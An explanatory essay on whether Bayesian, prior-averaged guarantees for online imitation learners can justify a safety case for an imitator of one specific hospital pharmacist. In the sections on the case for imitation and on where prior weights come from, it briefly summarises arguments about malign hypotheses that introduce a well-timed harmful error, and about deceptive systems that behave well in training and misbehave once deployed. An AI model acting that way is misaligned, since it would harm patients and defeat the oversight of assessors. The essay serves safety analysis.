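# Whether prior-averaged guarantees can support a safety case about one particular human

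## The imitator, the person it copies and the safety case

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns to act by copying the choices of a person, the demonstrator. Usually, engineers record the demonstrator at work, train the imitator on the recordings and only then put it to use. In some proposals, the imitator instead starts work at once. At each decision it either acts or makes a query, which means that it lets the demonstrator choose and learns from the choice. Queries are frequent at first and become rarer later. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) works out the mathematics of one such system, which starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and can always make a query.

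Suppose a hospital wants an imitator to copy one of its pharmacists, the demonstrator, by taking over most of her work and querying her about the rest. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes how a hospital pharmacist checks each order's dose, route, frequency and duration, and compares the order with the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, before the drug reaches the patient. Suppose also that the orders fall into 1,000 kinds and that she either approves or refuses each order. One kind is methotrexate tablets every day for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with that disease take the drug once a week, and the same dose taken daily can kill, so she would refuse the order. If the imitator approved it, that would be a catastrophic action, meaning one that causes harm nobody can undo and that the demonstrator would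 not take.

### Hypotheses about one pharmacist

The designer of the imitator has to supply a set of ways the pharmacist might behave, called the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability that she approves each kind of order. The designer also gives each hypothesis a prior weight w, the probability, before anyone has watched her work, that this rule is hers. The weights add up to 1 and together make up the prior.

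Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what she actually did, and rescales the weights so that they total 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. For example, a toy class might contain two hypotheses about how she responds to orders for full doses of a drug that the kidneys clear, for patients whose kidneys work poorly. On the strict hypothesis she refuses 95% of such orders, and on the lenient one 20%. The designer gives them prior weights of 0.3 and 0.7. She refuses the first three orders. The strict hypothesis gave that run a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.857, and the lenient one 0.2³, or 0.008. After rescaling, the strict hypothesis's weight has risen from 0.3 to about 0.98.

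Sometimes, though, two hypotheses agree about every order so far and differ only over daily methotrexate. Bayes' rule then multiplies both weights by the same number each time, so their ratio stays where the designer set it until an order for daily methotrexate arrives and the pharmacist decides it herself. For an extreme example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of order, and the designer gives equal weight to all 2 to the power 1,000 rules that approve or refuse each kind outright. After the imitator has seen her decide 999 kinds, two hypotheses remain with half the weight each, one approving the last kind and one refusing it, so it has learned nothing about that kind from the others. To learn about one kind of order from another, the imitator needs the designer to choose a prior that links them, for instance by giving more weight to rules on which a pharmacist who is careful about kidneys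 is also careful about methotrexate.

All of this assumes realizability, which means that the true demonstrator is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its weight, so a weight of zero stays zero. Suppose the pharmacist refuses more orders at the end of a night shift, but every hypothesis in the class depends only on the kind of order. Her real rule is then missing from the class, and the posterior will settle on something that only resembles it. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout and concede that it will not hold in many real settings.

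### The case for copying a person

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason to build imitators even though other methods produce more capable systems. They start with the largest risk, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore imitate anybody very poorly, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Such a system improves by becoming more competent, and nothing holds it to the sort of thing a person would do.

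Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter address concern what might develop inside the imitator. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person well requires deciding what to think about, so some part of the predictor may acquire the goal of predicting accurately and may then seek power in the outside world to serve that goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever observed its choices taking effect inside the computation. They argue that a model of its actions limited to those effects is simpler than one that includes effects on the outside world, and fits its experience equally well.

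Another objection, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, bears more directly on priors. Some hypotheses that fit a person's past behaviour might describe intelligent beings elsewhere who broadcast exactly that behaviour until the predictor relies on them, then introduce a well-timed mistake. This is an exotic kind of malign hypothesis, one that predicts the demonstrator well until a moment when a wrong prediction does great harm. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must draw their broadcasts from some distribution over worlds, and that a hypothesis that draws from the same distribution directly, without the beings, is simpler. A prior that favours simple hypotheses should therefore give the broadcasters very little weight. Christiano holds only that his argument may be correct. The two sides disagree about the size of a prior weight, which would be very small but not zero even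 if Cohen and Hutter are right.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is much more pessimistic about imitation. It argues that humans are agents whose goals are not always benign, so a system that copies them may copy deception and the urge for self-preservation along with useful skills. It focuses mainly on large language models, which learn from the writing of a vast number of people and can imitate any of them. Copying one trusted pharmacist removes much of that worry, but software can still act faster and at greater scale than the person it copies. A good imitator will also reproduce the pharmacist's own faults, so someone has to establish separately that she is worth copying.

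The extinction argument works for any human. Nobody has to know whose behaviour the system copies, because nobody it might copy has ever taken over the world. This doesn't carry over to the hospital, where pharmacists differ over drug orders. One refuses a borderline dose that another approves with a note to the ward, and each may be relying on habits that make her own practice safe. The claim that the imitator will not approve what this pharmacist would refuse is therefore a claim about her in particular.

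### Learning on the job without a reset

An advanced imitator may well imitate accurately, but one that learns on the job will be inaccurate at first. Whether that matters depends on whether its environment resets. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving system that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car, and they note that earlier mathematical work on imitation all assumed the first situation. They also give the more ordinary example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want.

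The hospital is like this in two ways. First, a patient who has taken a fatal dose cannot be treated again. Second, a mistake changes what happens next. If the imitator lets a dangerous order through, the doctor may write it again, and the imitator then faces repeated orders that the pharmacist would have stopped at the first. Errors can compound in this way even where the world does restart. Cohen and colleagues recount a result that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε per decision in the situations that the demonstrator gets herself into. Over a run of T decisions, its errors can add up to as much as T²ε, because one error can lead it into situations where it never saw her act. With ε at one in a million and T at 1,000, simple addition would give one expected error in a thousand runs, whereas the compounded bound allows one in every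 run.

Learning by trial and error does not solve the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a two-action example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner with no further information can find out which is which only by taking one of them. Most learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming, openly or not, that good performance later can make up for any error. Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor, so that it can find out about the bad action without taking it.

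In the pharmacy, a query does this job. Suppose that 99% of the posterior weight lies on hypotheses in which the pharmacist always refuses daily methotrexate, and 1% on hypotheses in which she always approves it. An imitator that acts on the average of its hypotheses will approve one such order in a hundred. An imitator that queries her when its hypotheses seriously disagree will send her the order. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in plain Bayesian prediction. It does not reliably restrain a reward-seeking agent, even when the person it predicts is trustworthy.

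An imitator that always queried would copy the pharmacist perfectly but save her no work, so its usefulness depends on how quickly the queries become rarer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* includes a small simulation in which a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three clients, who quit once it becomes clear that the choices do not follow their tastes. The imitator has about half a million hypotheses about the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried her about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests on only about 12,300 steps per run, so the agent still handled about 4% of the requests herself. This result is encouraging, but the case was easy because Cohen and colleagues built the simulated agent to match one of the hypotheses exactly.

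A query also doesn't make an order safe by itself. Surveyors of U.S. hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance, with exceptions, including for critically ill patients whom the wait might harm. If an imitator queries about such a patient at three in the morning, when the pharmacist is at home asleep, it avoids the risk of a wrong order but creates a risk of harm from the delay.

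### The safety case

Before the hospital runs the imitator, someone must decide whether it is safe enough. In many industries that decision rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers and government institutes have taken it up in the last few years. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes a developer using a safety case to model risks, state assumptions and argue convincingly that its system is safe. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence,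 and an argument that links the two.

For the pharmacy, the claim might be that, over the next year, the probability that the imitator approves an order which this pharmacist would refuse, and which does a patient irreversible harm, is below one in 10,000. The evidence might include a log of her past decisions, some trial runs and a mathematical theorem about imitators of this type. The argument has to explain why this evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which a claim about cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. The same mistake is easy to make with a theorem, because a reader who is sure the proof is correct can forget to check whether it proves the claim in the safety case.

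Theorems do have an attraction here. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment when they should follow a system through its whole life. An imitator that keeps learning will behave differently in June than it did in its January trials, and a theorem about its entire run covers June as well. Buhl and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose systems, admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for them, or how to quantify how confident we should be in its arguments. By comparison, a proved bound on the probability of disaster looks like a great advance.

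The assessor, who must accept or reject the safety case, should not be the designer. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument when developers write their own cases. They used outside reviewers' methods to examine a published case and found new concerns that materially affected its scope. In the pharmacy, the designer has also chosen the prior, and therefore some of the numbers on which the theorem depends.

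Many guarantees for imitators are prior-averaged, meaning that they bound the average risk over demonstrators drawn from the prior. Safety work usually averages over the people exposed to harm. If one order in a million goes wrong and a group of hospitals handles ten million, about ten patients are harmed, and they can be counted. A prior-averaged guarantee instead averages over possible pharmacists, nearly all of them hypothetical. The hospital will deploy an imitator of one particular pharmacist, and every patient will share whatever risk comes with her. An average risk of one in a million could mean that the risk is one in a million for each possible pharmacist, or that there is no risk for almost all of them and certain disaster for one whose prior weight is one in a million. If she is that one, treating more patients does not lower the average risk per patient, because the same fault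 is present for all of them. The assessor has to decide whether a bound on the average over pharmacists can support a claim about her.

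## Reading a guarantee and converting it into a statement about one person

The assessor needs to know what a theorem bounds before asking whether it supports the hospital's claim. Let the risk r(h) be the probability that the imitator takes at least one catastrophic action during the year if hypothesis h correctly describes the demonstrator, here the pharmacist. Even with h fixed, the outcome depends on chance, because nobody knows which orders will arrive and she may decide similar orders differently on different days. The prior affects r(h) only through the imitator, which uses it to decide when to query.

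The risk r(h) has to cover the whole year. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives each decision a payoff equal to its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplies the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If an imitator makes 10,000 decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, its chance of avoiding disaster all year is about 0.99, so r(h) is about 1%. That is a hundred times the hospital's limit of one in 10,000. A bound on the risk per decision therefore has to be converted into a bound on the yearly risk before any other step.

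Guarantees about r(h) come in four kinds. In the table, w(h) is the prior weight of h, Σ is a sum over every hypothesis in the class, and ε, δ and t are small numbers.

| Kind of guarantee | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Prior-averaged | Σ w(h) r(h) ≤ ε |
| With high prior probability | r(h) ≤ t, except on a set of hypotheses with total prior weight δ |
| Weight-dependent | r(h) ≤ f(1/w(h)) for every h, where f grows as w(h) shrinks |
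| Worst-case | max r(h) ≤ ε, with the maximum over the whole class |

### A thousand kinds of order

An imitator can do very well by one of these measures and as badly as possible by another. Suppose the designer has noticed that pharmacists approve nearly everything, and builds a class of 1,001 hypotheses around that. In one hypothesis, the pharmacist approves all 1,000 kinds of order, and the designer gives it a weight of 0.9999. In each of the other 1,000, she refuses exactly one kind, different for each hypothesis. The designer gives each of these a weight of 10⁻⁷, for a total of 10⁻⁴, so all the weights add up to 1. Suppose also that every kind of order arrives at least once a year, and that any order she would refuse would kill the patient.

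An imitator that approves every order and never queries copies the pharmacist perfectly if she approves everything, so r(h) is 0. If she refuses one kind, the imitator approves an order of that kind as soon as one arrives, so r(h) is 1. The prior average is 0.9999 × 0 + 1,000 × 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 10⁻⁴, exactly the hospital's limit. The guarantee with high prior probability looks even better, because the risk is zero except on a set of prior weight 10⁻⁴. But the hospital's pharmacist refuses daily methotrexate. If she approves the other 999 kinds, she is one of the thousand who refuse exactly one kind, and this imitator is certain to kill a patient.

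Ruling that out can take 1,000 queries. Suppose the imitator has asked her about 999 kinds and she has approved them all. Each approval eliminated one hypothesis and barely changed the weights of the others, so the hypothesis that she refuses the last kind still has a posterior weight of about 10⁻⁷. An imitator that must be safe for every pharmacist in the class has to ask about that kind too. If she approves it, all 1,000 queries were unnecessary.

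### What the expectation sign covers

It isn't always obvious which kind of guarantee a theorem gives. Many of the relevant theorems come from reinforcement learning and bound regret, the reward a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best way to act from the start. The expectation sign, written E, helps identify the kind. It stands for an average over everything random in the problem. If that includes the true environment or demonstrator, drawn from the prior, the guarantee is prior-averaged. If the truth is fixed and only the events vary, the bound applies to each possible truth separately. It is then weight-dependent if the prior weight appears on the right-hand side, and worst-case if it doesn't. Probabilities can be ambiguous in the same way. "With probability 99%" could mean for 99% of the prior weight, or in 99% of the years that one pharmacist might have.

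A prior-averaged guarantee can look almost the same on the page as a guarantee for one particular truth. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) studies a learner that draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The paper's formula for regret has an expectation conditional on the truth, θ, marked by "| θ" at the end. Its formula for Bayesian regret, the prior-averaged kind, omits "| θ".

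The phrase "for any prior" is easily mistaken for a worst-case guarantee. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) bounds expected regret for the same method in larger environments, whatever the prior. This would be a worst-case guarantee if the learner ignored the prior, because an assessor could put all the prior's weight on the real pharmacist and the average would then be her own risk. But posterior sampling takes the prior as an input, so a learner given that prior knows the truth about her before it starts and does well. Its performance is little evidence of how a learner with some other prior would do with the same pharmacist.

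The word "minimax" can mislead in the same way, because it usually refers to the worst case. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) settles an earlier conjecture by proving that unmodified posterior sampling, under any prior, has a Bayesian regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This is minimax-optimal in the sense that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a better rate against the hardest prior. But the expectation in the regret explicitly includes the draw of the true model, and the first line of the algorithm takes the prior as input. The theorem requires no minimum prior weight near the true model, which makes it very general but also means it gives no fixed bound for a model to which the prior assigns almost no weight.

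*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves, for a finite set of possibilities, that the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest achievable average regret under the least favourable prior, the one that makes the task hardest. A prior chosen to describe pharmacists is unlikely to be the least favourable one. In the thousand-orders class, the designer put 99.99% of the weight on the single hypothesis under which approving everything is safe.

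Other results do fix the truth first. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a weight-dependent guarantee. It bounds how often a posterior-sampling learner chooses badly in one fixed environment, as long as the prior puts significant probability near that environment. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a worst-case bound for a modified algorithm, but only for "communicating" environments, in which the learner can get from any state to any other. This excludes a hospital where a patient can die. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about their cautious imitator is easy to mistake for a prior-averaged guarantee because the imitator is Bayesian. But it is weight-dependent, since the expectation is over events with the true demonstrator fixed, and the bound contains 1/w.

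### Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning

A single paper can contain two kinds of guarantee. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent in an environment that may contain traps, which are states where it permanently loses value. In each round the agent either acts or delegates, Kosoy's term for querying an advisor. The agent seeks reward and uses the advisor mainly to learn what is safe.

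The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and gives each a weight of 1/N. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a best action with at least some minimum probability. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and plans its actions as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds and delegates if, under any of them, the advisor would never take that action. It also discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold, so that it can take small risks and stop delegating over very unlikely possibilities.

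In the pharmacy, if the 1,001 hypotheses had equal weights and this threshold were lower than those weights, the agent would ask about each kind of order the first time it arrived, including daily methotrexate. With the designer's weights and a threshold of one in a million, it would discard all thousand refusing hypotheses at its first update and never ask about refusals again. Kosoy's theorem assumes equal weights, so it doesn't apply to the second case.

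Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses and the average probability of delegating more than a given number of times. Kosoy calls this a Bayesian regret bound and remarks that a worst-case bound follows "at the cost of another factor of N". A corollary then makes the stronger statement, bounding the regret for each hypothesis separately. An assessor who read only the theorem would think the paper bounds only averages.

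However, the bound for the stronger statement weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound for each hypothesis is proportional to N to the power 3/2, and it falls only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds it cares about. If N becomes ten times larger, the horizon has to become a million times longer to keep the bound the same. With 1,001 hypotheses, the horizon would have to exceed 10¹⁸ rounds before the bound fell below its leading constant, which Kosoy leaves unspecified. At a million orders a day, that would take more than two billion years. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. Unless the constant is extremely small, the corollary therefore gives no useful guarantee for a hospital with a class of this size. Regret is also a poor measure of risk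 unless the designer sets the rewards so that one death reduces them greatly.

Related essays give other kinds of guarantee. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* has a result for each hypothesis in a finite class, but for an infinite list of hypotheses it shows only that the agent can learn each one in the long run. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a similar long-run result for any prior, but the speed of learning depends on the prior, and the essay leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of it. *Dimensional regret without resets* gives a guarantee only on average over the prior, for classes that may be continuous. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* relaxes the assumption that the advisor never does lasting damage, which matters in a hospital because even good pharmacists make mistakes. It allows some loss while a catastrophe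 is already threatening.

### Dividing by the prior weight

Suppose the safety case rests on a prior-averaged guarantee: Σ w(h) r(h) ≤ ε. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no single term can exceed the total. For the pharmacist's own hypothesis, therefore, w(h) r(h) ≤ ε, and dividing by the weight gives

r(h) ≤ ε / w(h).

If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the person's hypothesis h has a prior weight w(h) of 10⁻³, the bound ε/w(h) guarantees that her risk is at most 10⁻³. That is ten times too weak for the hospital, which needs a bound of 10⁻⁴ and so a weight of at least 0.01. When w(h) is no larger than ε, the bound is 1 or more and therefore uninformative. For example, if ε is 10⁻⁴ and the hypothesis that a pharmacist refuses one kind of order out of a thousand has a weight of 10⁻⁷, the bound is 1,000. To bring her bound down to 10⁻⁴, the designer would have to prove an average of 10⁻¹¹.

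The average alone can't give a tighter bound, since all of the risk might come from her hypothesis. The division also requires that r(h) is never negative. Some theorems instead bound how much worse the learner does than a fallible mentor, and that quantity is negative wherever the learner does better. Gains under some hypotheses can then offset a large loss under another in the average.

An appendix by Osband and colleagues makes the same division, dividing the average regret by the prior probability of the set of environments that contains the truth. They conclude that posterior sampling performs well in the long run in any environment that the prior does not rule out. This is reasonable in their setting, because dividing by the weight multiplies the bound by a constant, and average regret per step shrinks towards zero, so a long enough run makes up for any constant. A hospital can't rely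 on a longer run in this way, because if ε bounds the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, running the imitator for longer does not reduce ε/w(h).

The weight w(h) also depends on how finely the designer divides the class. If ten nearly identical hypotheses replace one, each gets a tenth of the weight and the bound becomes ten times worse, although nothing about the pharmacist has changed. In a continuous class, each hypothesis may have zero weight. A natural remedy is to use the combined weight of all hypotheses close to the truth. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) does this for a patient Bayesian learner. It restricts the prior so that, with high probability, every posterior keeps at least a fixed amount of weight near the truth, and then transfers a bound on average regret to each fixed truth.

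To borrow this method, the assessor would have to show that nearby hypotheses carry similar risks. That could easily be false in the pharmacy. A hypothesis that agrees with the pharmacist about 999 kinds of order but disagrees about daily methotrexate is very close to her by most measures. Yet the imitator that never queries is perfectly safe under one and certain to kill under the other.

In some problems the risk is the same whatever the truth, so no conversion is necessary. Russo and Van Roy give an example where the unknown is the direction of an arrow of fixed length, and every direction is equally likely. The problem looks the same from every direction, so posterior sampling has the same regret for all of them, and the average equals the worst case. An assessor could look for this kind of symmetry in an imitator, but would have to check that it covers everyone in the class. The thousand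 pharmacists who each refuse one kind of order are symmetrical among themselves, but the class also includes one who approves everything, which lowers the average.

### Adding up the exceptions

Suppose instead that the theorem says r(h) ≤ t except on a set of hypotheses with total prior weight δ. Nothing limits the risk inside that set, so the assessor has to count it as 1. If the pharmacist is a draw from the prior, the total risk is then at most

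δ + (1 − δ)t.

With δ at 0.01 and t at 10⁻⁴, the total is about 0.0101, almost all of it from δ. Improving the theorem until t was one in a billion would still leave the total at about 0.01, so a safety case that emphasizes t and mentions δ only in passing emphasizes the wrong number.

The same arithmetic came up in the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) discuss in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident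 of the stronger figure could treat the weaker one as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is legitimate. An expert with doubt x about a claimed failure probability y should put the overall chance of failure at no more than x + y − xy, which is the formula above with doubt in place of δ. To justify a bound of one in 1,000 from a claim of one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Doubt then accounts for nine tenths of the permitted risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a reason to be wary of anyone who declares a very small doubt, because the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents have so often been wrong.

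An assessor can turn a prior average into this form, and sometimes a designer will already have done so. If the average risk is ε, Markov's inequality implies that at most ε/t of the prior weight has a risk above t. So an average of 10⁻⁶ implies that at least 99% of the prior weight has a risk of no more than 10⁻⁴. Russo and Van Roy use the same inequality to get from Bayesian regret to a statement that holds with high prior probability. But this conversion loses information. Putting 0.01 and 10⁻⁴ back into the formula gives a total of about 0.01, ten thousand times the original average. If the designer has proved an average, the assessor should ask for it.

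### When the assessor disagrees with the prior

Both calculations so far take the designer's prior at face value. The assessor may have other ideas. Let c(h) be the assessor's credence in h, meaning the probability the assessor gives to the pharmacist's behaving as h describes. Suppose that c(h) is never more than C times the prior weight w(h), for any hypothesis in the class. Then the assessor's expected risk is

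Σ c(h) r(h) ≤ C × Σ w(h) r(h) ≤ Cε.

Russo and Van Roy give a more general form of this inequality, for someone who holds one prior but, for convenience, acts as though they held another. The imitator keeps using the designer's prior, and the assessor changes only the weight given to each r(h).

Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and the largest disagreement is over a hypothesis that the designer weighted at 0.001 and the assessor weights at 0.05. Then C is 50 and the assessor's expected risk is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, within the hospital's limit. The inequality is therefore useful when the designer and assessor broadly agree. C equals 1 only if they agree about every hypothesis.

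The inequality becomes less useful as the assessor learns more about the pharmacist. Suppose she mentions in an interview that she would never approve daily methotrexate, and the assessor becomes nearly certain that she is the one among the thousand who refuses it. The assessor's credence in that hypothesis is then close to 1, but the imitator's prior doesn't reflect the interview and gives it a weight of 10⁻⁷, so C is about ten million. At full certainty, C is 1/w(h) and Cε becomes ε/w(h), the bound for one known person. If the assessor gives any credence to a hypothesis that the prior leaves out, no finite C exists and the inequality fails.

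Disagreement can also be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to the same set of hypotheses. Since r(h) lies between 0 and 1, the assessor's expected risk is at most ε + d when this distance is d. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) uses the same distance to bound the expected reward that posterior sampling loses with a wrong prior. The bound is proportional to d times the square of the number of decisions, up to logarithmic factors.

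For rare disasters, C is usually the better measure, because a distance of 0.01 could add a percentage point to a risk that should be below one in 10,000. But a small oversight can make C very large. If the designer gave a hypothesis a weight of 10⁻¹² and the assessor gives it 10⁻⁵, C is at least ten million, although that hypothesis can add only 10⁻⁵ to the assessor's expected risk. The assessor could set aside a few such hypotheses, count their risk as 1, and apply C to the rest.

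### One hospital or ten thousand

The prior average is sometimes exactly the number somebody needs. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each install the never-querying imitator, each copying its own pharmacist, and the prior correctly describes the population these pharmacists come from. The average risk is 10⁻⁴, so about one hospital should suffer a catastrophe, and the chance that more than five do is about six in 10,000. A health ministry could compare that expected harm with the harm the imitators prevent, and could be fairly sure that the total would be close to the forecast. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) makes the general point that Bayesian guarantees are especially useful when a learner meets many problems drawn from the same prior.

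If all 10,000 hospitals copy the same pharmacist, the expected number of catastrophes, averaged over the prior, is still one. But the actual number will be zero if she approves everything and 10,000 if she refuses one kind of order, so a forecast of one is certain to be wrong. The total was predictable in the first case because the people varied, and adding copies of one person adds no more variety than adding patients does. Bishop and colleagues also warn against multiplying up a cautious failure probability for a single demand to cover a system's whole life.

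Even with 10,000 different pharmacists, the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the prior matches the population. If one pharmacist in 100 refuses exactly one kind of order, but the designer's prior assumed one in 10,000, about 100 hospitals will suffer a catastrophe. The ministry would find this out because the number of catastrophes would soon exceed the forecast, and it could then withdraw the imitators or correct the prior. A hospital with one imitator and one pharmacist can't make that comparison. It will see either no catastrophe, which is likely under almost any prior, or one, by which time it is too late for the patient. Until then, the figure of 10⁻⁴ rests on the weights the designer chose, and its usefulness to the assessor depends on whether those weights express anyone's considered belief about that pharmacist.

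## Deciding whose beliefs the prior has to express

Subjective Bayesians hold that a probability is somebody's degree of belief, or credence, and that people can have credences about a single event as well as about a long series. On this view, an average over hypothetical pharmacists can be a statement about the real one. Suppose the assessor's credence c(h) equals the prior weight w(h) for every hypothesis. The assessor's probability that the imitator will cause a catastrophe with this pharmacist is then

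Σ c(h) r(h) = Σ w(h) r(h) ≤ ε.

The relevant number for this assessor is ε itself, because only someone who already knew which hypothesis was true would have to divide it by w(h).

An assessor who shares the designer's prior should treat a 10⁻⁴ chance of having the wrong pharmacist like a 10⁻⁴ chance of a random fault, at least for one imitator used for one year, even though the risk from an imitator that never queries is really either 0 or 1. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and somebody draws one and tosses it. The coin can land only one way, but anyone who hasn't seen it should still treat heads and tails as equally likely. Asking the pharmacist a few questions might remove the risk of having the wrong pharmacist, just as looking at the coin would show how it must land, but no question removes the risk of a random fault. A Bayesian would ask if asking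 were easy. Otherwise, on this view, the assessor need only give the hospital the probability.

The argument is valid, but it works only if the assessor really believes the prior. Designers often choose their weights for other reasons.

### Where the weights come from

A designer may just want weights that help the imitator learn. One popular choice gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program that approves every order is very short. A program that refuses one kind of order out of 1,000 also has to specify that kind, which takes about 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. So the hypothesis that the pharmacist refuses only daily methotrexate gets at most about a thousandth of the weight of the hypothesis that she approves everything. The hypotheses that she refuses every order and that she approves every order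 get about the same weight because their programs are equally short, but nobody who has worked with a pharmacist believes the two are about equally likely.

Such a prior can still be good for learning. Cohen explains why in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the cautious imitator. The bound on a full Bayesian's prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(h). If the weight of the truth falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, that logarithm triples, while ε/w(h) becomes a million times larger. A designer who cares only about prediction therefore needn't worry much about the exact weights.

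In the same discussion, Kosoy proposed training a predictor on many artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. The predictor would earn a reward for accurate predictions and nothing for a query. Kosoy argued that running it in n of these environments would reduce its probability of failure in the real one to roughly 1/n. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that a deceptive system could behave well during training and misbehave once it recognised the real world. Kosoy answered that the system could not recognise the real world, because realizability makes it one more draw from the same prior.

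Hubinger had taken realizability to mean only that the prior gives the truth some positive weight. Kosoy replied that in a Bayesian setting it means bounds scale with the truth's prior probability, and that, in essence, "we can pretend the true environment was sampled from the prior". Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty, but added, "I would seriously question the practical applicability of such an assumption."

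Kosoy's reply conflates two guarantees that an assessor has to distinguish. The first is a bound that scales with the truth's prior probability w(h), such as ε/w(h), and it requires only that w(h) be positive. The second treats the truth as a draw from the prior, which gives a bound of ε without dividing by w(h), but it requires the prior to describe how the truth came about or what somebody believes about it.

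Kosoy's test would not reveal the difference. Suppose the designer tries the never-querying imitator on 30,000 simulated pharmacists drawn from the thousand-orders prior. About three will refuse some kind of order, and the imitator will fail with those three. The test gives a correct estimate of the average, about 10⁻⁴, but no evidence about whether the hospital's own pharmacist would refuse some kind of order.

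Christiano had raised a similar doubt earlier in the discussion. Kosoy had suggested that if a simplicity prior heavily favoured malign hypotheses, people should conclude they probably live in the kind of world those hypotheses describe. (Kosoy later marked part of this argument as wrong.) Christiano replied that such reasoning needs a "very strong match" between the priors people write down and their real ones. Kosoy thought a "good enough" match was achievable, and compared it to the way any two reasonable programming languages produce similar simplicity priors.

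The effect of changing the language that defines a simplicity prior depends on what the prior is used for. The weights under two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2 to the power k, where k is the length in bits of a program that translates one language into the other. Even an implausibly short translator of 30 bits allows a factor of about a billion. That factor has little effect on a bound that depends on the logarithm of the weight. But if the assessor's credences exceed the designer's weights by a factor of a billion, an average of 10⁻⁶ under the designer's prior gives the assessor a bound of 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Hubinger's doubt is therefore justified here, where a simplicity prior neither describes how pharmacists come to be nor expresses anyone's opinion of them.

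The designer could instead fit the prior to real people, say by recording the decisions of 5,000 pharmacists. The average would then estimate the risk for a pharmacist picked at random from the same population. Other people could check that figure, which is a great advantage in a safety case. But the figure is the assessor's probability for this pharmacist only if the assessor knows nothing that sets her apart. The hospital didn't choose her at random, and the assessor probably knows where she trained and which wards she covers.

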